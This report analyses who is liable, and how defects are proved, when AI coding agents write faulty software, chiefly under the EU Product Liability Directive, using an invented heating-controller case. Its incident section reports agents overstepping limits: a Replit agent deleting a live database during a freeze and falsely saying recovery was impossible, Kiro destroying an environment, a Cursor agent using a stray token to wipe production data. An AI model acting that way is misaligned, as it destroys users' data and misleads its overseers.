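# Legal Liability and Evidence for Defects in Software Written by AI Agents

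## What agent-written software is, and how a fault in it becomes a legal claim

When software written by an AI agent fails and someone suffers a loss, liability law determines who pays. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, tests and changes software over many steps with little human direction. Businesses use coding agents to work on websites, cloud services and the programs inside household devices. Most of the law that applies, namely product liability, negligence and contract law, is older than coding agents. The EU also has newer rules on product safety and cybersecurity.

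In this report, software is agent-written if a coding agent wrote or changed a material part of it, regardless of who approved the result. The software maker is the business that puts the finished software or device on the market under its own name (the "manufacturer" in EU legislation), and the agent vendor is the business that supplies the coding agent to the software maker. One company can be both. A fault is an error in the code, while a defect is a legal finding that a product is less safe than the law requires. Many faults, such as a misspelt menu, are not defects, and a product can be defective even if its code runs exactly as its author intended.

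### How a coding agent changes software

A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as "stop the app from freezing when the connection drops". The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. It reads the files that look relevant, makes an edit, runs the program's automated tests, reads any error messages and edits again, usually until the tests pass. A passing test covers only the conditions that the person or agent who wrote it thought to test. The agent then submits its edits as a proposed change, called a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. Once someone approves it, the change joins the main copy of the code, and an automated pipeline builds the new version and sends it out to servers or devices. An agent with enough permissions can also carry out these last steps itself, or run commands directly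 on the live system, called production, without first proposing a change.

People can oversee an agent's work at several points, but they can skip nearly all of them. Before the work starts, somebody decides which files, passwords and systems the agent can reach. During the work, the agent may have to stop and ask for permission. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the user choose which actions need permission, and notes that some coders prefer fewer stops because it saves time. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in the title, let the agent make and execute its changes from start to finish. It wiped out his live website and a database holding years of course data, which he restored with help from his cloud provider's support staff.

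The next chance to inspect the code is the review of the proposed change, called a pull request. Runtime's *AI-generated code still needs a human touch* cites a 2020 rule at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, that a team member had to approve every change before it went to production. Anthropic now sells a team of agents that reviews pull requests but leaves approval to a person.

How much an approval is worth depends on what the reviewer did. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review tools, described an AI assistant that wrote code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. He said the code might have passed a quick review but would have taken down the database in production.

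### Three failures and who took the blame

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was "vibe coding" an app, which means describing what you want and leaving the code to the AI. He was using the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. During a freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent ran destructive commands against the live database. By SaaStr's count, it deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, after eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then generated messages wrongly stating that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data by hand, so the lasting loss was mostly time.

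Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, in a post that NDTV quoted, promised a refund and a postmortem. SaaStr mainly blamed Replit's design, which used a single database for both testing and live data, though it half-conceded some fault for never suspecting this. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, including for database changes, which a lawyer defending Replit would emphasize.

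The second incident happened inside Amazon. In mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers their cloud costs. The Financial Times, relying on four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Kiro's chosen fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. Amazon replied in public that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool could have produced the same result. It said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also made peer review mandatory for production access. (Press reports of a later rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes are,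 according to Amazon, false.)

The two accounts disagree mainly about which cause to blame. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence. Both accounts can be true, because the agent took a destructive step and a person's permissions, which were wider than expected, made that step possible. Calling the cause "user error" would hardly matter to an outsider suing Amazon, because Amazon both employed the engineer and made the tool. It would matter a great deal to a business that had bought Kiro and suffered the same accident, because the error would then be the customer's.

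PocketOS, the third case, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, that held the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. That Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that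 Crane confirmed on Monday that the data was back.

Crane blamed both vendors. Cursor had advertised guardrails that failed, he wrote, and Railway had let a single request destroy a volume without confirmation, kept backups in the same volume and issued tokens with unlimited reach. He contacted lawyers and left the responsibility of Anthropic for a later post. (He also published the agent's own account of its error, which he called a confession.)

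Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system honoured it as it would have honoured a request from any script. He said narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the steps for creating a token had not made the right choice obvious. Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite. It has since extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through its programming interface. Crane and Abdelwahab contradict each other on whether a customer could have chosen a narrower token. A court would want to see Railway's settings as they stood on 24 April, and would probably give neither post much weight.

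### What the courts have decided so far

In all three incidents the harm came from a command that an agent ran, not from faulty code that an agent wrote and a business shipped to its customers. Most of the liability rules are meant for the second situation.

No ruling on harm from agent-written code was known as of early December 2026. In *AI and the Law*, a series from the law firm Wilk Auslander, litigator David Partida describes the case law on autonomous AI as sparse but developing fast. He writes that courts are turning to negligence, product liability and the law of agency, and that responsibility has so far tended to fall on the business that deployed the AI.

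In the nearest pending case, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026 because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the central allegation is that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The claim rests on California's computer crime law, so a judgment may reveal little about liability for faulty code.

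According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It would probably also prevent a software maker from putting the whole blame on its coding agent.

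### Four routes to responsibility

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes. In the EU a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. Only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for damage to property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. Neither Lemkin's company nor PocketOS could have used it to recover for lost business records. American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where the court treated a mass-market chatbot app as a product when it ruled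 on the plaintiffs' pleadings.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level a court expects of a reasonable person or business in the defendant's position) and thereby caused the loss. Companies as well as individuals can sue in negligence, and they can sue anyone in the chain, including an agent vendor or a hosting firm with which they have no contract. The main obstacle is that English and American courts usually refuse to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury or damage to the claimant's own property. The car rental firms would face that obstacle if they sued Cursor, because they lost bookings and working time but none of their property was physically damaged.

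Only the parties to a contract can sue for breach of it, with some exceptions. The claimant must show a promise, a breach and a resulting loss. Damages can include lost profit, and the claimant often doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the contract may cap damages or exclude categories of loss. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway and could bring claims under its agreements with them. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so they could sue it even though it was a victim too. PocketOS would then try to recover that money from Cursor and Railway, as far as the terms it had accepted allowed.

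Under regulation, a public authority takes action instead of a claimant. The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to meet security requirements, handle vulnerabilities after sale, and keep technical documentation showing how the product complies with the law. Authorities can demand this documentation, order a correction or recall, and impose fines, even if no one has suffered a loss. Injured parties do not receive the fines, but a breach of the Act may help them in a civil claim. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

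### The heating case

The following case is invented. A software maker sells connected heating controllers in the EU from January 2028, so both the new directive and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply. It uses a coding agent, bought from an agent vendor, to maintain the controllers' software. In December 2028 the agent writes an update, an engineer approves it after four minutes, and the software maker sends it to the controllers over the internet.

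The update mishandles a sensor time-out. When a temperature sensor stops responding, the new code keeps using the last reading it received. If that reading was warm, the controller leaves the heating off while the building freezes.

| Who suffers | What happens | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 300 homes | Pipes burst, 8,000 each | 2,400,000 |
| 20 shops | Stock lost, 45,000 each | 900,000 |
| Two people | Hospital treatment | No figure set |
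| A service firm | Lost trade, no property damaged | No figure set |

The priced losses total 3.3 million euros, but the legal routes for claiming them differ across the four rows. A homeowner with a flooded kitchen has suffered damage to private property, a shop has lost goods it held purely for business, and the service firm has suffered only financial loss.

In a second version of the case, the sensor code works, but the update leaves the controller's remote interface, which owners use to adjust the heating by phone, without authentication. The controller therefore accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. An intruder turns the heating off, and the same losses follow. Because a criminal act now comes between the fault and the burst pipes, the software maker can blame the intruder.

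## Deciding who is liable under the EU Product Liability Directive

A homeowner whose pipes burst after the heating update would probably start with product liability, because it requires no proof of carelessness. The EU's rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Member states must pass national laws to implement a directive, so the homeowner would sue under a national act, such as Germany's or Croatia's. Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or milder than the Directive's, except where the Directive allows them. The numbered recitals before the articles explain what the legislators intended. They aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and recital 13 causes much of the uncertainty about coding agents.

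### Whether the new law applies

The Directive covers products that reached the EU market, or went into their first commercial use, after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, its text covered only products from after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covered only those from before 9 December, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December.

Whether the Directive applies depends on when the product came onto the market, regardless of when the accident happened. It therefore covers the controllers in the heating case. If the software maker had instead sold them in 2025 and sent out the same faulty update in December 2028, the homeowner could argue that the update turned an old device into a new product. Recital 40 supports this argument if the update is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, the update must change the device's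 original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter or increase the danger. A rewritten sensor routine would probably fail the first requirement. The homeowner could also argue that the update, as software, is itself a product and reached the market in 2028. Nothing in the Directive's text rules this out, though a court might treat the update as part of the old device.

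If both arguments failed, the old rules would apply. They deduct 500 euros from property claims, a deduction the new Directive abolishes (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). They also let a manufacturer argue that the defect arose after sale, which would be a complete defence in this case.

The next step is to check that the item is a product. A heating controller obviously is one, and Article 4 includes software as well. According to recital 13, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. An online service also counts as a component of a device if the device cannot perform one of its functions without it. The service that lets owners adjust their heating by phone would qualify, but an ordinary internet connection would not.

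Under the directive, information is not a product. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor who advised the German parliament on its bill, applies this rule to chatbots in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026). He sees no claim under product liability law if a chatbot gives somebody grossly wrong medical advice and the person falls ill.

Free and open-source software is also outside the Directive if its authors develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A coding agent may well add a volunteer's library to the controller's code. If the library fails, the software maker that built it into a commercial product is liable under the Directive, and the volunteer is not. Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free. Software supplied in exchange for personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.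 Januschewsky, a consultant who builds his own tools with Claude Code, doubts that a free download on a company's website would qualify, although he isn't certain. Article 4 supports his view because its definition of supply includes free supply in the course of business.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons have a claim of their own for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data. They can recover the resulting material losses, such as lost income after an injury. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

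Article 6 allows full compensation for damage to property that someone uses for both work and private life, such as a laptop, but none for damage to data used for both. According to recital 22, the legislators excluded this data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

| Loss in the heating case | Recoverable under the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes in 300 homes, 2,400,000 euros | Yes, if private owners live there | Damage to private property |
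| Stock of 20 shops, 900,000 euros | No | Property used only for business |
| Hospital treatment of two people | Yes | Personal injury |
| Lost trade of the service firm | No | Pure economic loss |

So at most 2.4 of the 3.3 million euros in priced losses are recoverable this way, and ownership could reduce that figure. If a housing company owns some of the homes, it cannot claim for the pipes, although its tenants can claim for their own ruined furniture. A private landlord's claim is less certain, because a court could regard a rented flat as property the landlord uses only for business. Nobody can recover the price of the controller. Damage to the boiler is recoverable if an installer connected the controller on site, but not if the boiler manufacturer built it in.

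A homeowner's insurer that pays for the repairs can take over the claim, because Article 5 extends the right to compensation to anyone who succeeds to it by law or contract. The software maker may therefore face claims from a few insurers instead of 300 households.

Wagner calls the exclusion of business property absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a damaged private car can claim under the Directive, but the owner of a delivery van damaged in the same accident cannot. He would like national law to cover business property too, but doubts that EU law permits this, since the Court of Justice ruled against France over a similar extension under the old directive. The shops in the heating case therefore need another basis for their claims, such as negligence or contract, which Article 6 does not affect.

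### Who counts as the manufacturer

A business is a manufacturer if it develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it. The software maker meets several of these conditions, so it is a manufacturer whether an engineer, a contractor or a coding agent wrote the faulty code.

If the software maker is outside the EU, the homeowner can also sue the importer and the maker's authorised representative in the EU or, if there is neither, the fulfilment company that stored and shipped the controllers. A shop that sold the device is liable only if no responsible business in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Someone who substantially modifies a device without the original maker's consent and then sells it is treated as its manufacturer. This could apply to a refurbisher that has a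 coding agent rewrite the software of used controllers, but the refurbisher can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't change.

Software that never leaves the business can also create liability. Januschewsky notes that the desktop tools he writes for his own use never go on the market, but Article 4 also treats a person who develops a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer. If the product was never on sale, the Directive applies from its first commercial use. A building manager who has an agent write a program to run the heating in its own blocks, without selling it, could owe compensation to a tenant whom the program injures. Using a chatbot to draft letters, Januschewsky's other example, is different because it creates no new product.

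### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Recital 30, a court judges this by the expectations of the general public, so it disregards what this homeowner expected. The court considers the product's design and instructions, foreseeable use, interaction with other devices, and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers its failure to do so, which would matter if the software maker advertised frost protection.

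Sensors fail, and members of the public can reasonably expect a heating controller not to let a building freeze when one does, so the homeowner has a strong case that the product was defective. The engineer's four-minute approval adds little to that case, because Article 7 concerns the safety of the product and not the quality of the work behind it. Likewise, a software maker cannot show that an unsafe update was not defective by proving that three engineers reviewed it for a week. A warning in the manual that updates "may contain AI-generated errors" would not help the maker either, because, according to recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

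The software maker will presumably release a corrected update soon after the accident. Under Article 7, a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so the homeowner cannot prove a defect by pointing to the update alone.

In the second version of the heating case, the defect would be the unprotected remote interface. Recital 32 allows a court to find a product defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. The software maker could not reduce its liability by blaming the intruder, because Article 13 rules out any reduction when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Only the injured person's negligence can reduce the award, for example if they negligently fail to install an update that would have prevented the harm (Recital 55).

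Wagner identifies a contradiction between Articles 7 and 10 that national parliaments could not safely resolve. Under Article 7, a product that falls short of legally required safety is defective, but under Article 10, a breach of mandatory safety rules only raises a presumption that it is. He expects the Court of Justice to have to choose between them.

### The defences, and what sending updates does to them

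The software maker must prove any defence it relies on. Some of the defences in Article 11 seldom fit software, such as the defence that the product reached the market against the maker's will. Unpredictable behaviour by an AI system is not a defence. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm.

Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist at the time of sale if the defect comes from software, including updates, within the "manufacturer's control". This would otherwise be the most obvious defence for the controllers, because their sensor code worked when they were sold and became faulty eleven months later. It would be a good defence for a kettle or a ladder, because the manufacturer has no influence over those products once they leave the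 factory.

Article 4 sets out two alternative tests for control. A manufacturer has control if it carries out a change or supplies a component or update itself, or agrees to somebody else doing so. It also has control as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does. The software maker passes both tests even when the agent writes and releases the update, because the agent works with the maker's permission. According to recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another service merely by leaving a technical opening that a stranger could use to make it.

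The second test can apply to a company that has stopped supporting a device. If its servers can still deliver updates to the controllers, the company still has control on the plain wording, and Article 11(2) also blocks the defence where the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Recital 51, the Directive creates no duty to provide updates, but the company may still have to pay for damage caused by a missing one. The claim normally expires ten years after the device came onto the market. A substantial modification restarts that period, while an ordinary update does not.

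Control also affects which date a court uses to judge a product's safety. According to the explanatory notes to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), if the manufacturer still has control when the damage occurs, safety is judged as of that date. A device that met every expectation in 2028 could therefore be defective by 2031 without any change to its code.

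#### Could anyone have found the fault?

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Under Recital 52, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the software maker's own engineers knew. The text has no exception for checks that would have been expensive.

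For the sensor fault, this defence looks hopeless. Programmers have long known that code can keep using an old reading after a sensor drops out, and unplugging a sensor on a test bench would have revealed the problem. Suppose instead that the fault were subtler and only a second AI tool would have caught it. After the accident, the homeowners' expert runs such a tool on the update, and it flags the error within minutes. If that tool was on sale in December 2028, the fault was discoverable and the defence should fail, even if the software maker had never heard of the tool.

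The software maker could fairly object to such a demonstration because the expert knew there was an error and roughly where it was, may have used a newer model, and may have rerun the tool until it gave the right answer. A fair test would use a version of the tool available at the relevant time, give it the whole update and no hints, and report every run. Even if the tool found the fault in only two of twenty runs, a court could reasonably conclude that somebody could have discovered it. The software maker has to show that no accessible method would have found it, including a machine-checked proof if one was feasible.

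The date can also work against the manufacturer. Under the German bill, the state of knowledge is also assessed at the time of the damage if the manufacturer's control continues until then. Tools available a year after release might easily find a defect that no tool could detect at release, and the manufacturer could still have corrected it before the damage occurred. The defence would then mainly protect the manufacturer from liability for new problems, such as an attack on an encryption method that every expert had thought sound, and only until the attack becomes known.

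Even before AI tools, the defence had little practical value in Germany. Wagner knows of no manufacturer that succeeded with it in 40 years. Germany is still keeping it, except for genetic engineering products. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, as Article 18 permits.

Article 15 invalidates any contract term that limits or excludes liability towards the injured person. National law can't limit or exclude that liability either, for example by setting a financial ceiling. A licence that says the software is experimental and used at the owner's risk would not stop the homeowner's claim. Businesses can still divide the loss among themselves by contract.

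### Whether the agent vendor is liable too

If the software maker is small, it may be unable to pay 2.4 million euros, and the homeowners will look for a second defendant, most obviously the agent vendor. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and each can owe the injured person the full amount. The difficult question is whether the code the agent wrote is a component for which the vendor is liable.

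#### The case against liability

Recital 13 excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product because it is information, like e-books and media files. Source code is the text that programmers read and edit before it is built into a program that a device can run. A coding agent typically delivers source code. On this reading, the agent's vendor has supplied information, and the software maker created the product when it accepted the code, built it into firmware and shipped it. Wagner's chatbot example is similar, because a person is harmed by acting on words that an AI system produced.

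The vendor can also rely on the definition of "manufacturer" in Article 4, which refers to a person who develops or produces a *product*. If source code is not a product, the vendor can argue that it did not manufacture anything that ended up in the controller.

#### The case for liability

Article 4 defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is integrated into a product or connected with it. Code in a controller's firmware fits that definition, and a recital cannot override an article. The recital's exclusion can also be read more narrowly, because the same recital describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". Unlike code printed in a textbook, the controller's code was executed, and the pipes froze as a result.

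A component need not be a product in its own right, either. The German government takes this view in the notes to its bill, mainly with connected digital services in mind. Recital 36 supports it indirectly. Where someone adds a component *outside* the product manufacturer's control, the recital allows a claim against the component's manufacturer if the component is itself a product. It sets no such condition for components added within that control, such as the heating update. The German notes repeat the exclusion of pure source code without explaining how it fits with the liability of component makers, and they do not discuss coding agents.

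Based on the Directive's text alone, the better argument is that executed code can be a component. The homeowners must also show that the vendor *manufactured* that component. A company that sells a lathe doesn't manufacture the parts its customers make with it, and the software maker, like a lathe operator, chose the task, ran the agent on its own code and approved the result. But a lathe can't work out the shape of a part from a one-sentence request, as an agent can. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers and works out the whole solution, the vendor looks more like a subcontractor that delivers finished parts. No court has chosen between these comparisons, and the answer may vary with how much direction the customer gave.

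Even a vendor that counts as the component's manufacturer can escape liability through a special defence if it proves that the defect resulted from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. This defence would be strong if the engineer had told the agent to keep using the last temperature reading during a time-out. If the task was only to stop the controller from crashing when a sensor fails, the defence looks weak because the agent itself chose to use the last reading.

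The homeowners might try to avoid the component question by treating the agent as the defective product. It is software, and recital 13 names AI system providers as manufacturers. The homeowners would have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, that this led to the bad update, and that the update led to the burst pipes. One bug would not prove that the agent was defective, since people generally know that coding agents make mistakes and that users should check the agents' work. A known tendency to remove safety checks without telling the user would be stronger evidence. The vendor would also argue that its product had only supplied information, which brings back the dispute over recital 13.

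For now, the homeowners have a clear claim against the software maker and an uncertain one against the vendor. This uncertainty also affects the software maker, because Article 14 gives it a right of recourse only against others who are liable under the Directive. If the vendor is not liable, the software maker has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

#### When the agent does the damage itself

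The source-code problem does not arise when the agent causes harm by running a command. If a retired teacher asks a coding agent to sort the family photos on her laptop and it erases the drive, the agent is software, the vendor is its manufacturer, and the agent's execution caused the harm. Her private photos are data that the Directive protects. She would still have to prove a defect, but few people would expect an agent asked to sort photos to delete them. If she had carelessly switched off the approval prompts, a court could reduce her award.

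She may not recover much. Under Recital 20, compensation can include the cost of restoring data, but someone with a free backup has usually suffered no material loss. Wagner expects claims over private data to be generally small, such as the price of buying an e-book again. Germany's bill gives no compensation for sentimental value.

The outcome is less clear when an agent wipes a hosting company's server and destroys customers' private photos. The customers use the photos privately, while the hosting company stores them as part of its trade. The purpose of protecting private individuals suggests that the customers' use should be decisive, but Article 6 does not specify whose use counts.

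### Where the Directive has become national law

The member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and many were going to be late. Reed Smith's late-summer survey found that three of the 27 had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany became at least the fourth. Its parliament adopted the new act on 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October.

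| Position in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

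Some of these states will have made progress since then. Slovakia and the Netherlands already had bills in parliament and were aiming for the autumn. Austria published a draft in October and closed its consultation on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

A homeowner in a state that is late in transposing the Directive cannot sue the software maker under it, because the Court of Justice ruled in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a consumer cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. The old national product liability act remains in force, and under *Marleasing* (1990) national courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A judge can fairly easily read an undefined word like "product" to include software, but would find it harder to remove an express defence, so the software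 maker might still succeed by arguing that the defect arose after sale.

The homeowner could then sue the state. In *Francovich* (1991) the Court held that a member state must compensate people for losses caused by its failure to transpose a directive meant to give them rights. *Dillenkofer* (1996) made such claims easier by holding that taking no measures to transpose a directive by the deadline is itself a sufficiently serious breach. The homeowner would still have to show that they would have been compensated if the state had transposed the directive on time, and would probably need to pursue the software maker first.

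The European Commission can also take action against member states that miss the deadline to legislate. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes the usual first step, a formal letter that gives the government two months to respond. The letter puts pressure on the government to legislate, but it doesn't compensate anyone for damage.

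## Proving the defect and its effect in a European court

Article 10 of the new Directive requires the homeowner to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A plumber's invoice is enough to prove burst pipes, but proving the defect and the causal link depends on code that the homeowner has never seen and records that the software maker holds. Article 9 gives claimants a way to obtain evidence, and Article 10 adds five rebuttable presumptions, under which a court treats a fact as proved until the other side disproves it. No court had applied these rules by early December 2026, because the Directive did not yet cover any products.

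National law decides how sure the judge must be. According to recital 48, it often requires a high degree of probability.

### Proving a defect from circumstantial evidence

Claimants could prove a defect indirectly under the 1985 directive, and they still can. The leading case concerned a Frenchman who had three hepatitis B injections between December 1998 and July 1999 and developed the first signs of multiple sclerosis that August. Medical research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. According to the Court of Justice's summary of its ruling, *Judgment in Case C-621/15 N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD* (2017), a national court may find both a defect and a causal link if the evidence is "serious, specific and consistent" and a defect is the most plausible explanation. The relevant evidence here was the short interval between the injections and the symptoms, the lack of any family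 history and a significant number of reports of similar cases.

Such evidence is weaker the more often the same facts occur without a defect. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2017), which advised the Court on the case, mentions studies showing that 92 to 95% of people with multiple sclerosis have no family history of it. A patient's lack of family history is therefore weak evidence against a vaccine.

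The homeowners have a similar problem, because some pipes burst in any cold week. Suppose that when the frost came, 30,000 controllers had installed the update and 30,000 similar ones in the same region had not. If pipes burst in 300 homes in the first group and 15 in the second, about 15 of the 300 would probably have had burst pipes anyway, so the update would account for the other 285, or 95%. Only the software maker knows which controllers had installed the update.

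*Boston Scientific* (2015) helps claimants when nobody can examine the individual device. According to Michelmores' *What constitutes defective product*, the manufacturer had found a component in its pacemakers and defibrillators that made failure 17 to 20 times more likely than normal. The Court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any of them as defective without proof that the particular one is faulty.

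It is less clear whether this ruling applies outside medicine, a question that Michelmores raises. The Court emphasised how vulnerable the patients were, which favours a narrow reading. However, the operative wording, which In Principle quotes in *New criterion for evaluating product safety*, covers products "such as" pacemakers, which suggests that pacemakers are only an example. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, objects that manufacturers will pass on the extra cost and price out poorer patients. The Court answered that the old directive aimed to divide the risks of modern technology fairly between producers and injured people.

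A homeowner may not need this ruling, because every controller running the update contains the same faulty code, while a pacemaker from a suspect series may be sound. Once an expert has demonstrated the fault on one controller, a homeowner whose controller was lost in the flood mainly has to prove that it ran the same version on comparable hardware.

### Getting evidence from the software maker

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. According to Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive*, this will be a big change in many member states, which have had very limited disclosure rules until now.

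The Directive doesn't define "plausible", and the nearest guidance comes from competition law. The association Ius Omnibus sought documents from the hotel group Meliá to prepare a damages claim for Portuguese consumers (Wolters Kluwer, *Pre-Action Disclosure of Evidence in Damages Claims*, 2026). In January 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that plausibility requires only a "reasonably acceptable" assumption of liability (Jones Day, *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases*, 2026). Noerr's *ECJ on disclosure of evidence in antitrust damages cases* (2026) calls this a lower standard of proof, but not a merely formal one. A European Commission decision that a company had broken competition law through its distribution agreements was not enough by itself to demonstrate harm and causation. By analogy, a recall notice for the controllers might not be enough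 either, so the homeowner should add photographs, a plumber's report and some evidence that their own controller had received the update.

The software maker must then disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This could include the code before and after the update, test results, other customers' complaints and the session log, which records the agent's instructions, files read, commands run, outputs and approvals. A log stored on the agent vendor's servers is arguably at the software maker's disposal if the software maker can download it.

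Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate. Under Recital 42, courts should avoid non-specific searches for irrelevant information and protect lawyers' confidential communications. A request for records of everything the agent ever did would probably fail, while a request for records of changes to the sensor routine in the month before release would have a good chance of succeeding.

The court can also require the software maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Recital 42 covers new documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. A judge could order a table showing which controllers had installed the update, when their sensors stopped responding and which owners reported damage. The recital gives no basis for ordering new tests or a log of an unrecorded session.

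In France, independent experts have mostly done this kind of work. *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), a commentary from the law firm CMS, says that defendants will now have to help claimants make their case, sometimes against their own interests.

The homeowner may also have to disclose evidence, such as boiler service records or the settings in their heating app, if the software maker shows that it needs them to defend itself.

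#### Trade secrets

A court can order disclosure even if the evidence contains a trade secret. Under recital 45, it can restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearing, or allow access only to redacted versions. The software maker might ask for these protections if the session log reveals how its whole system works.

Wagner considers the German protections inadequate. He wants an *in camera* procedure, in which the judge and neutral people such as experts see the secret material but the opposing party, and possibly its lawyers, do not. This would restrict the claimant's right to be heard, but he argues that it would help claimants enforce their rights. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) also want stronger safeguards. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), they object more broadly that disclosure contradicts basic principles of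 German civil procedure and will force companies to produce elaborate documentation. Wagner replies to critics who fear American-style discovery that the EU has already decided to require disclosure and Germany has to implement that decision.

The German government expects disclosure to cost companies a total of about 26,000 euros a year, according to the notes to its bill. That seems low, since a single dispute over a large codebase could cost as much.

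#### What national law decides

Recital 43 leaves several matters to the member states, including disclosure before a lawsuit, how specific a request must be, evidence held by third parties and sanctions for refusing to disclose. A homeowner's ability to obtain evidence may therefore vary considerably between countries.

Germany's bill gave claimants no right to disclosure before suing. Wagner sees little need for one, because a software maker that expects a disclosure order has a reason to show its evidence early if doing so would discourage a hopeless claim.

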